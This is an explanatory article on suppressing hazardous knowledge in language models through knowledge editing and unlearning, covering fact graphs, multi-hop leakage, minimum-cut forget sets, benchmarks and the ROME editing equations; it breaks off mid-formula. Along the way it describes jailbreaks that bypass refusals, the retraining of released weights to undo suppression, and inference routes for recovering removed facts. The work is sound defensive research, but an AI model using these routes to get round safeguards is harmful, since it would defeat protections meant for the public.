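# Suppressing harmful knowledge in language models by editing their internal knowledge graphs

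## What it means to edit a language model's knowledge graph

A large language model learns facts from the text it trains on, and a small share of those facts could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. One response is knowledge editing, which makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that shape every answer. The edit alters chosen facts and aims to leave the others as they were. Developers can use it to correct outdated facts. Applied to harmful knowledge, the same techniques should stop a model from recalling particular facts without making it worse at anything else. Unlearning is a broader term for any method, applied after training, that aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned chosen material.

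Researchers sometimes describe these methods as editing the model's knowledge graph, but "graph" has three meanings in this field, and what is true of one kind of graph can be false of another.

### Triples and graphs

A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object. The sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle" becomes (Space Needle, city, Seattle). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) wrote facts this way in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and the format has become the usual one for editing. An edit replaces the object, so after a change to (Space Needle, city, Paris), the model should place the tower in Paris. According to *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026), a good edit must make the model give the new object in reply to the original wording and to paraphrases of it, while keeping predictions for unrelated prompts largely the same. A request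 to unlearn supplies no new object, so the model should just stop giving "Seattle" as the tower's city.

A knowledge graph represents many triples, with things as nodes and relations as edges. Triples that share a thing connect at its node, so (Space Needle, city, Seattle) and (Seattle, state, Washington) meet at Seattle.

The most familiar kind of knowledge graph is a database outside the model. Anyone with access can read it row by row, and deleting a row removes that fact from the database. Some systems let a model consult such a database while it answers, and the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this external memory from memory held in the weights. Deleting a row does not change the weights, but a database can still help to choose edits to them. The essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* sketches a procedure that goes through a table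 of triples on an unwanted topic and overwrites the object of each one in the model, though it expresses doubt that anyone could compile a complete enough table.

The fact graph is the set of triples that a model can state. A researcher could draw it by prompting the model many times and recording the answers, so it describes the model's behaviour.

The nodes of the component graph are the model's own parts, rather than entities such as Seattle, and its edges are the connections along which those parts pass information. Interpretability researchers look for "circuits" in this graph. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for a specific behaviour.

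An edit changes numbers inside a language model's component graph, with the aim that a fact graph drawn afterwards would differ in one edge. The model doesn't store a literal graph of facts, with an entry for the Space Needle that points to a city. In a database that did, changing the city would immediately change the answer to a query that follows the edges from the Space Needle to its city and on to its state. But the essay on model editing cites tests in which most editing techniques failed to carry a changed fact through to its logical implications, and concludes that these techniques "aren't quite 'editing a knowledge graph'".

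Triples also leave out some kinds of knowledge. *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023) divides the capabilities worth removing into facts and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Thomas Kwa replied that some knowledge fits neither category. Programming skill, for example, does not reduce to a list of facts, yet it seems possible to remove. Some hazardous expertise is probably similar, and editing triples will affect only the part that someone can write down as facts.

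### How a model recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it maintains a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a bare encoding of the token and which every layer adds to. At layer *l* the update is

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

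where *x* is the residual stream at one token, *a* the contribution from attention and *m* the contribution from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP works on one token at a time. The weights are the fixed numbers inside the attention heads and MLPs, whereas the model computes the residual stream afresh for every prompt.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) compares the residual stream to a bank of sliders, one for each property a token might have, which the attention heads and MLPs push up or down. In Beckmann's idealised example, one part of an MLP detects that "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together, and the next part raises the slider for "plays basketball". The association is stored in the weights that link the two parts, and in the simplest case it could be a single weight. MLPs in real models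 represent more properties than they have neurons, so a property is usually spread across many neurons.

The evidence for this picture began with a technique that Meng and colleagues call causal tracing. They ran a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and they recorded every internal state. In the second they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which made "Seattle" much less likely. The third run kept the noise but put back one recorded state at a chosen token and layer. If *P* is the probability of the right answer, the effect of that state is

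$$IE = P_{restored} - P_{corrupted}$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that token, with a peak contribution of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take a subject as input and output what the model has memorised about it.

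That left open how the model picks the one property the prompt calls for. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking parts of the computation and seeing what stopped working. In their account, the model processes the Space Needle prompt roughly as follows.

1. In the early layers, MLPs load the last token of "Space Needle" with properties of the tower, whether or not the prompt has any use for them. When Geva and colleagues switched off the early MLPs in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words that they could read from this token fell by about 88%. Switching off attention instead cost less than 30%.
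2. The relation, here "is in downtown", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last token look back at the loaded subject and carry over the property that fits the relation, "Seattle".

In the third step, the model selects the answer. Just before this step, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words that the subject's token pointed to. At least one attention layer then ranked it first in 68% of GPT-2's queries, compared with 31% for MLP layers. Some attention heads also hold pairings of subject and property in their own weights, so an edit confined to MLPs leaves those pairings in place.

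Later work supports the outline but weakens the idea that each fact is stored in one specific place. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models matched the original findings, but in models built on Qwen, including a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention layers contributed more than early MLPs. Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, searching for the smallest set of layers that had to process the subject before the model could answer. This processing usually finished early, on average by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with Geva and colleagues. But most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and in more than 80% of cases the search also found a different,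 deeper set of layers that was sufficient. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

They do not know whether a model uses the deeper routes in ordinary operation or only when an experimenter disturbs the usual one. But the model's behavior under disturbance is what matters for removing a fact, because an edit is itself a disturbance.

### Refusing, suppressing and erasing

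Suppose a developer decided that the location of the Space Needle was hazardous, and a user asked which city the tower stands in.

A model with refusal training would decline to answer. This training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests without trying to remove the knowledge behind the answers, so the early layers may load "Seattle" just as before. If an edit had suppressed the fact, the model might say "Portland" or produce nonsense, while its weights still held the right answer. If the fact had been erased, the model might also say "Portland", but its weights would no longer hold the fact in any form that rewording the question, reading the internal states or retraining the model could recover.

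The user cannot tell the last two models apart, but their internals can differ a good deal. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that unlearning methods tend to create neurons that suppress the answer, while the neurons that carried the knowledge stay largely intact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A model's output depends on its final decoding stage, while the information in its internal states depends on earlier layers, so training can suppress the output without removing that information.

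Authors disagree about what counts as removing knowledge rather than suppressing it, which makes papers hard to compare. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased once no prompt can recover it, even if light retraining could. By that test, two common unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, erase knowledge. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, are much stricter and would reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that imitate retraining. Exact unlearning yields a model whose weights follow the same probability distribution as those of a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ, up to a stated tolerance. Much of what the literature calls unlearning offers no such guarantee, and Yoon and colleagues would call it suppression, editing or refusal. *SoK* (2025) explains that many methods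 only suppress knowledge because full removal may require changing every weight, which scales badly and can damage the model, and because it is hard to guarantee that the removal worked.

Refusal training takes fewer resources than editing a model's knowledge and is already the main safeguard, but it leaves harmful knowledge available to anyone who gets past the refusals, as some people do. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that a model without the knowledge would be safer even after a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusal), because it would have no useful information to give. They were considering closed models, which a company runs on its own servers, where it can also filter requests and keep an unrestricted version for vetted researchers.

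Those outer defences disappear when people can download a model's weights. Baser and colleagues note that once a developer releases a model, users can inspect, change and query it however they like. They count more than 395,000 such text-generation models on the hosting site Hugging Face as of August 2026. Any protection must be in the weights themselves, but users can retrain those too, which may undo the suppression. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), purely behavioural suppression holds only against people who query a model from outside under standard conditions.

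### Measuring what a model has lost

Every removal method must specify which facts or texts to remove (the forget set) and which the model must keep (the retain set). The forget set may be one triple for a single edit, but it is usually a body of text when the target is a whole field. Li and colleagues used biology papers and pages from the code-hosting site GitHub as forget data, and general text from Wikipedia as retain data.

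Researchers commonly use two multiple-choice tests together to check the result on hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues built one of them, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions avoid the most dangerous material and cover knowledge that leads up to it, is close to it or forms part of it. To test whether these questions are a good proxy for the dangerous material, the team set aside 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

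A low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The scoring takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates most likely. Because the model cannot decline to answer, the test can detect knowledge that refusals would hide in conversation. The test cannot distinguish suppressed knowledge from erased knowledge, so Yoon and colleagues class it as a measure of suppressed capability.

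The companion test, MMLU, checks for damage to the rest of the model's knowledge. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced it, with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law and history to computer science. A good result is a WMDP score near 25% and an MMLU score close to where it started. In a preprint version of the WMDP paper, which used a larger question set, unlearning lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

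An average over so many subjects can hide a large loss in one of them. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyses 56 subjects with 13,232 questions in total, and the median subject has 173. A model that dropped from 60% to guessing in one such subject would lose less than half a percentage point overall. Zephyr-7B's scores, for example, fell steeply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, but it kept most of its performance in college biology and computer science.

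## Which facts must be removed so that a harmful fact cannot be worked out

A forget set that lists only the harmful fact is usually too small, because the model may know other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with invented people. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores has a child named Wyatt Ross. After training, the model no longer states this, but it still states that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. Anyone who gets those two answers can work out that Wyatt is Camila's child.

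The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them: the facts themselves, whatever they imply, whatever those conclusions imply in turn, and so on until nothing new appears. What follows depends on which rules of inference one allows. The rule at work in the Flores case is

$$(A, husband, B) \wedge (C, father, B) \rightarrow (A, child, C)$$

Let *K* be the facts the model knows, *R* the rules, and Ω(*K*, *R*) the closure. If a method removes a set of facts *U*, Wu and colleagues say that it has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* only if

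$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

A method could meet this condition by erasing everything the model knows, so they also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing the whole set stops the model from deducing the target, but removing only part of it does not. A target often has several such sets. For the Flores fact, a developer could remove the target and the husband fact, or the target and the father fact. Removing the husband fact may require removing other facts too. If the model also knows that Camila is Xavier's wife, it can deduce the husband fact from that, so the search must also cover facts that imply the ones being removed.

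Wu and colleagues automated this search. For every combination of facts that implies the target, their algorithm removes one fact at random, then treats that fact as a new target. At the end, it restores any fact that did not need to be removed. Repeated runs give different minimal sets, and the algorithm found between 6 and 17 such sets for more than half of the facts in their data.

Logicians have studied the same problem. In 1994, Hansson introduced *kernel contraction*, a way to give up a belief so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. According to the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), the method finds every minimal set of beliefs that implies the unwanted one and drops at least one belief from each. Which beliefs to drop is a matter of preference, and a developer removing harmful knowledge would obviously prefer to lose as little harmless knowledge as possible.

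### The cheapest cut

For example, a model should not reveal a secret T about an invented substance S. The model links S to T directly and also through two intermediate things, X and Y. Removing a link may also remove some harmless facts that depend on it.

| Edge | Harmless facts lost if cut |
|---|---|
| S–T | 0 |
| S–X | 1 |
| X–T | 4 |
| S–Y | 3 |
| Y–T | 1 |

Cutting only S–T removes no other facts, but it leaves two routes to the secret. To close them, the developer must also cut one edge on the route through X and one on the route through Y. There are four ways to choose these two edges.

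| Edges cut, besides S–T | Total cost |
|---|---|
| S–X and Y–T | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| S–X and S–Y (isolates S) | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| X–T and Y–T (isolates T) | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| X–T and S–Y | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The minimum cut has a total weight of 2. Isolating S, so that the model can no longer connect the substance to anything, means removing facts with a total weight of 4. Finding the cut with the lowest total weight is called the minimum cut problem in graph theory, and standard algorithms solve it quickly even for large graphs.

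*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) sets a similar condition for real models: the chosen facts must include at least one from every path that supports the target. It also allows for facts that a model only half knows. If *u*(*t*) is the model's confidence in fact *t*, the confidence of a path *P* is that of its weakest fact:

$$C(P) = \min_{t \in P} u(t)$$

If a model's confidence were 90% in S–X and 40% in X–T, the path through X would have a confidence of 40%, the lower of the two. A developer could therefore close a path by sufficiently lowering the model's confidence in any one fact on it.

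The example is simplified, mainly because it treats every connection as an inference. Two people born in the same place are connected in the fact graph, but that is no reason to think they are related. Inference can also work without a path. Someone who knows that one of three towns hosts a festival, and that two of them do not, can name the third, although no chain of facts leads from the festival to that town. Many inferences are also only plausible. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, and the rule above would then give the wrong answer. When a rule needs several facts at once, finding the best set to remove is much harder than finding a minimum cut. Wu and colleagues note that an exact search for the minimal set that best matches what a method removed can be NP-hard, so they use a sample of minimal sets instead.

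Models are also worse at combining facts than the example assumes. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews work in which models answered two questions correctly but failed on a question that required both answers. This weakness makes a model less likely to work out the secret unprompted, but it offers little protection against a determined user, who can ask for each fact separately and combine them.

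The costs in the table are also doubtful because they assume that a method can cut one edge without affecting similar edges. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared the weight changes involved in unlearning different facts. By that measure, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. Much of the change affected representations that the two facts share, such as the concept of a capital. Cutting an edge can therefore remove more knowledge than its listed cost suggests.

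### Drawing the graph out of the model

A developer needs to know which edges the graph contains before choosing which to cut. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) builds a graph of supporting facts from the training data, using GPT-4.1 to extract triples from question-answer pairs. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) instead builds the fact graph by questioning the model itself.

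They begin with one triple, such as (Harry Potter, school, Hogwarts), and extend the graph in a loop:

1. They turn the triple into a question and check that the model gives the expected object. If it keeps failing after people have reworded the question, they discard the triple.
2. They ask the question again, this time telling the model to reason step by step. The reasoning brings up related facts, such as Harry's house being Gryffindor, which the model then rewrites as triples. People delete the false ones and add any that the model missed.
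3. They join the triples into a graph and list the chains that lead from the original subject to the original object, up to five steps long. They keep a chain only if it plausibly implies the original fact. New triples go back to step 1.

The resulting benchmark has 1,406 chains, including 24 with one step and 619 with five. Baser and colleagues tested five knowledge editing methods on it. After each edit, they asked the model the question for every step of a chain and recorded how often it still gave the old answer.

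Their first measure, indirect fact recovery (IFR), estimates multi-hop leakage. For a chain *i* with *n* steps, let *R* be the product of the probabilities that the model gives the original answer at each step before the edit, and *R′* the same product afterwards. Then

$$IFR = \frac{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}} \cdot \frac{R'_i}{R_i}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}}$$

A model might answer both steps of a chain correctly every time before an edit. If it then gets the first step right four times out of five and the second every time, the chain keeps 0.8 of its strength. The square root gives shorter chains more weight. A low IFR means the old fact is hard to reach.

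The second measure, preservation, checks the surrounding knowledge. It covers the triples in the graph whose subject is not the subject of the edit, and averages how much of each one's original probability remains:

$$Preservation = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{t \in E} \frac{p'_t}{p_t}$$

A good method would have a low IFR and a preservation score near 1.

| Method | Llama3-8B: IFR | Preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: IFR | Preservation | GPT2-XL: IFR | Preservation |
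|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.509 | 0.890 | 0.496 | 0.869 | 0.461 | 0.663 |
| MEMIT | 0.550 | 0.857 | 0.577 | 0.859 | 0.484 | 0.683 |
| RECT | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.569 | 0.851 | 0.516 | 0.689 |
| PRUNE | 0.187 | 0.696 | 0.514 | 0.765 | 0.211 | 0.587 |
| ROME | 0.134 | 0.685 | 0.332 | 0.669 | 0.196 | 0.500 |

No method both blocked the indirect routes to the target fact and preserved the facts around it. ROME leaked least on every model, but apparently by damaging the surrounding facts, half of which were lost on GPT2-XL. AlphaEdit preserved the most on Llama3 and Qwen2.5 but left the indirect routes at about half their strength. Direct questions revealed little of this leakage. On Qwen2.5, MEMIT's IFR was 0.097 for single-step chains and 0.741 for five-step chains.

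Many routes can lead to one well-known fact. In the Harry Potter case, Baser and colleagues extended the graph until it held 100 chains from Harry to Hogwarts, then used AlphaEdit to change his school to Ilvermorny, another one in the same fictional world. When asked directly, Llama3 named the new school, and the edit got a perfect score on the usual test of success. But 80 of the 100 chains still worked to some degree. Two-step chains, such as Harry to Gryffindor to Hogwarts, kept 0.814 of their strength. The paper reports an overall IFR of 0.780 for this case, but its formula, applied to its scores for each chain length, gives about 0.63.

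The two measures partly conflict. IFR counts the triple (Gryffindor, belongs to, Hogwarts) as a leak because it completes a chain, while preservation counts it as knowledge to keep. A method can satisfy both only by cutting edges that start at Harry himself, such as the one to Gryffindor. In the example with substance S, this corresponds to isolating S, which has a total weight of 4, twice that of the smallest cut. Preservation would not register this loss because it excludes facts about the edited subject. ThinkEval also asked each of the five methods to change a single triple, without asking for changes to the supporting facts. It therefore measures what a single edit leaves behind, not how well the same methods would do at removing a whole cut.

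### Unlearning one family tie

Wu and colleagues had the same aim for unlearning methods but wanted data in which they knew every rule. Real knowledge bases were too incomplete. For example, some listed country A as a neighbour of country B but not B as a neighbour of A. So they invented 100 people over four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules linking the relationships. They trained four language models on these facts and then tried to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

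The comparison covered four methods. *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse to make the target text less likely. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) also makes the target less likely, but limits how far the model drifts from the original. The *task vector* method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. *Who's Harry Potter* also uses an overtrained copy, but to lower the probability of the words that the copy favours.

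For each target they measured recall, the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that the method removed. As there can be many such sets, they used the one that the method came closest to removing in full:

$$Recall = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A perfect method would score 1 on both recall and accuracy. Each method has a setting that controls how aggressive it is, so Wu and colleagues raised it until recall reached 0.8 and then recorded the accuracy.

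| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

In the best result, gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, 23% of the other facts were still lost. The data has 700 facts, so removing one meant losing roughly 160 others. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much damage, so most of the loss came from trying to remove the supporting facts as well, and a single target can have more than ten of these.

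A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient threshold. If even one fact in a minimal set survives, the target can be deduced again, unless the method happens to have removed another fact which that deduction needs. A developer who needed to make the target impossible to deduce would have to remove more facts and would lose more of the model's other knowledge.

Unlearning did the most damage to facts closely related to the target. After gradient ascent, the two Llama models retained more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. Larger models generally performed better than smaller ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that larger models capture the relations between facts better, which would help the removal of one fact spread to the facts that imply it, but they did not test this.

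None of the four methods had access to the rules or to a list of supporting facts. As with ThinkEval, the results show that removing a fact does not reliably remove the facts that support it. They do not show how efficiently a method could remove those supporting facts with a well-chosen forget set.

### Inference from weaker evidence

In real-world data, unlike in an invented family, few facts follow from others by strict rules. A model might forget who runs a company and still know who chairs its meetings and signs its contracts, which is good evidence of who runs it but not proof. Wei, Niu and colleagues based the test in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* on evidence of this kind. They used YAGO3-10, a knowledge base of over a million triples drawn largely from Wikipedia, and chose 200 facts that each of two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, already knew.

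After unlearning, they collected whatever the model still knew that might support the target. Starting from the target's subject, they took candidate triples from YAGO and asked the model whether each was true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options. They kept a triple if the model chose "Yes" and its uncertainty was low enough. They measured uncertainty as entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

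where the *p* values are the probabilities of the three options, and set the limit at 1 bit. A model that was split evenly between "Yes" and "No" would be exactly at the limit. They then repeated the process from the objects of the triples they had kept, up to three steps from the subject.

The judge was another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. It received the surviving triples with their confidence levels and rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the target, with instructions to use no other knowledge. The unlearning effectiveness score is the average relative drop in this rating, so 1 means the target can no longer be inferred and 0 means unlearning made no difference. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated the score in the conventional way, from the target triple alone.

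One of the target facts was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. Unlearning made the model unsure of this, but the model still output that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from these two facts, although they only make it plausible and don't strictly imply it.

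Across five unlearning methods, each with several variants, the score fell by at least 20% in most cases once the judge could see the supporting facts, and by over 30% in more than half of the cases. The table shows selected results. "Locality" is the share of 2,000 neighbouring facts on which the model gave the same answer as before. SCRUB and NegGrad+ train on facts to keep as well as facts to remove, and LoRA trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

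| Model and method | Training format | Score, target alone | Score, with supporting facts | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SCRUB (LoRA) | Sentences | 0.211 | 0.033 | 0.997 | 63.1% |
| Llama3-8B, NPO (LoRA) | Questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 0.936 | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NPO (LoRA) | Questions | 0.055 | 0.004 | 0.929 | 64.1% |
| Llama3-8B, NegGrad+ (full) | Questions | 0.956 | 0.904 | 0.175 | 62.7% |
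| Qwen2.5-7B, SCRUB (full) | Questions | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.607 | 61.0% |

The high scores mostly came from methods that also destroyed the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. NegGrad+ made the targets very hard to infer from Llama3, but the model then changed its answer on more than 80% of neighbouring facts. Its MMLU score hardly changed from the original 63.3%, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

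NPO on Llama3 came closest to removing only the supporting triples. It removed about 94% of them and left about 94% of the neighbouring answers unchanged. But the same method had almost no effect on Qwen2.5. The question format may also have inflated the Llama3 result. Wei and colleagues point out that training on questions pushes a model away from particular answers such as "Yes", and the test used the same kind of question.

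Facts in which the model had less confidence also mattered. When Wei and colleagues tightened the uncertainty limit, so that the judge received only higher-confidence facts, unlearning appeared to work better. A forget set built only from confident answers would miss some of the facts from which the harmful one can be worked out.

The scores also depend on the judge, o4-mini, whose ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 test cases. The students sometimes missed routes in graphs of 50 to 100 triples, and o4-mini sometimes missed inferences that took several steps. A stronger judge would probably find more routes, so these results may understate what a capable attacker could infer.

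### Questions that use a fact without naming it

A suppressed fact can also leak through its consequences. A model that no longer gives a person's nationality might still name the continent their country is in. Whether the model uses the nationality or reaches the continent another way, its answer narrows down the nationality for the user. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested for such leaks with six forms of reasoning. Most earlier multi-hop tests, including the GONE benchmark, use only chained reasoning. Qian and colleagues added questions that require other forms, such as eliminating alternatives, applying a general rule to a case, or reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

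Six unlearning methods were tested on Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of Qwen3, and the relative fall in accuracy was measured for each kind of question. Gradient ascent cut Llama's accuracy by 72.0% on direct questions but by only 33.3% on elimination questions. With task vectors, accuracy fell by 63.5% on chains and by 27.6% on backward reasoning. Unlearning sometimes made the model better at using the fact. Llama's accuracy on questions about applying a rule rose by 54.8% after a method that shifts the model's attention away from key words.

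The form of reasoning that leaked most depended on the method. Elimination was among the forms that leaked most under gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors on all three models, whereas methods that target particular words tended to do well on elimination and badly on rules and backward reasoning. A test limited to chains would therefore make some methods look safer than they are. A forget set built by cutting paths would have the same effect, because a model can answer an elimination question from facts about the alternatives.

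### Procedures

These four tests use family relationships, encyclopedia facts and the plots of novels. Qian and colleagues say their test covers only explicit factual knowledge, and they list WMDP, the standard test of hazardous knowledge, as having no multi-hop questions. The experiments give good reason to expect that hazardous facts would leak in the same way, but none of them measured this.

A more basic problem is that dangerous expertise is often knowledge of how to do something, which triples represent poorly. For example, the triple (dough, rising time, two hours) records one fact from a bread recipe, but a baker also needs to know that shaping comes after rising, that the dough needs longer in a cold kitchen, and what to do if it is too wet. With enough effort, someone could give each step its own node and add edges for order and quantity. But the rule about cold kitchens relates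 time, temperature and the state of the dough together, and an experienced baker's sense of when dough is ready has no obvious object to put in a triple.

Even a complete graph of a bread recipe would give little guidance on which facts to remove. If a model forgot the rising time, it could estimate one from similar breads or suggest a different recipe. Removing one fact breaks a chain of reasoning, but a procedure with a gap may still be useful to someone who can fill it by guesswork or experiment.

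Some procedures depend on a detail that is hard to guess, and removing that detail might do more good than removing a hundred general facts. Cutting triples could work in such cases if the detail fits in a triple, the model cannot infer it from its other knowledge, and users cannot easily look it up. A developer would need an expert in the field to identify the detail.

*ScEdit* (2025) comes closer to testing procedures. It edits a fact and then tests the model with "How" questions whose answers are multi-step instructions, checking whether the new fact appears in them and whether neighbouring facts stay the same. Each edit still changes only a single triple, so the benchmark can show whether changing a fact affects the instructions that depend on it, but not whether a model can forget how to carry out the task.

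## Overwriting a harmful association in the weights

After choosing which triples to remove, a developer has to change the weights the model uses to recall them. The best-known approach, locate-then-edit, finds where in the component graph the model recalls a fact, then calculates a change to the weights there that makes the model return a different object. ROME and MEMIT established this approach in 2022. Newer methods outperform both but build on the same equations. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent the approach.

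### How an edit works

An MLP contains two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. In the locate-then-edit picture, everything up to the second matrix turns a token's residual stream into a list of numbers called the key, *k*. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into the MLP's output, the value *v*:

$$v = Wk$$

At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value carries properties such as its city. The same matrix maps keys to values for every subject, so no fact has a separate place in it. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, uses four steps to change the value that one key retrieves.

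1. **Find the layer.** Causal tracing points to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues checked this by trying edits at each layer and token position of GPT-2 XL. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and those at layer 18 carried over best to paraphrases.
2. **Compute the key.** Run the subject's name through the model after each of 50 short random texts, record the input to *W* each time, and take the average. This makes the key depend less on whatever comes before the name.
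3. **Choose the new value.** Without changing any weights, search for an output vector that makes the model predict the new object, such as "Paris", when it replaces the MLP's own output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
4. **Change the matrix.** Alter *W* so that *k* retrieves the new *v*, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

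The last step has an exact solution. If *r* = *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the new value and what the matrix returns now, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^T}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

Here *C* = *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys from ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from a sample of Wikipedia. It records how heavily ordinary keys use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse tilts the edit away from the busiest ones. The effect on any other key *q* follows directly:

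$$W'q - Wq = r \cdot \frac{k^T C^{-1} q}{k^T C^{-1} k}$$

When *q* is the edited key, the fraction equals 1 and the output moves all the way to *v*. The output for every other key moves along the same line, by an amount that depends on that key's overlap with *k*. An edit to one subject therefore affects any subject with an overlapping key.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts, making one edit at a time. After an edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the false object a higher probability than the true one, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrases. They also tested prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true object, such as other buildings in Seattle. The true object was more likely than the false one in 75.4% of these prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing.

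ROME edits work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name the tower when asked for a landmark in Seattle. Removing a harmful fact would therefore take a second edit, with the subject and object swapped.

### A worked edit

Suppose a model has learned that orvite, an invented mineral, is blue. For simplicity, its keys and values have two numbers each. The first number of a value pushes the model towards "blue" and the second towards "green". *W* is the identity matrix, so it returns every key unchanged. *C* is also the identity matrix, which means ordinary text uses both directions equally.

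Orvite's key is *k* = (1, 0), which retrieves (1, 0), or blue. The developer wants the model to answer "green", so *v* = (0, 1) and *r* = (−1, 1). The formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Orvite now retrieves (0, 1), as intended. The output for a neighbouring mineral with the key (0.8, 0.6) used to be more blue than green. The edit shifts it by (−0.8, 0.8) to (0, 1.4), so the model now outputs green for this mineral too. A third mineral, whose key (0, 1) has no overlap with orvite's, keeps the same output.

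### Editing thousands of facts

ROME edits one fact at a time, which is too slow and too damaging for a long forget set. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to write many facts at once. If *K*₁ holds the keys of all the facts to edit and *R* holds their gaps, the change to one matrix is

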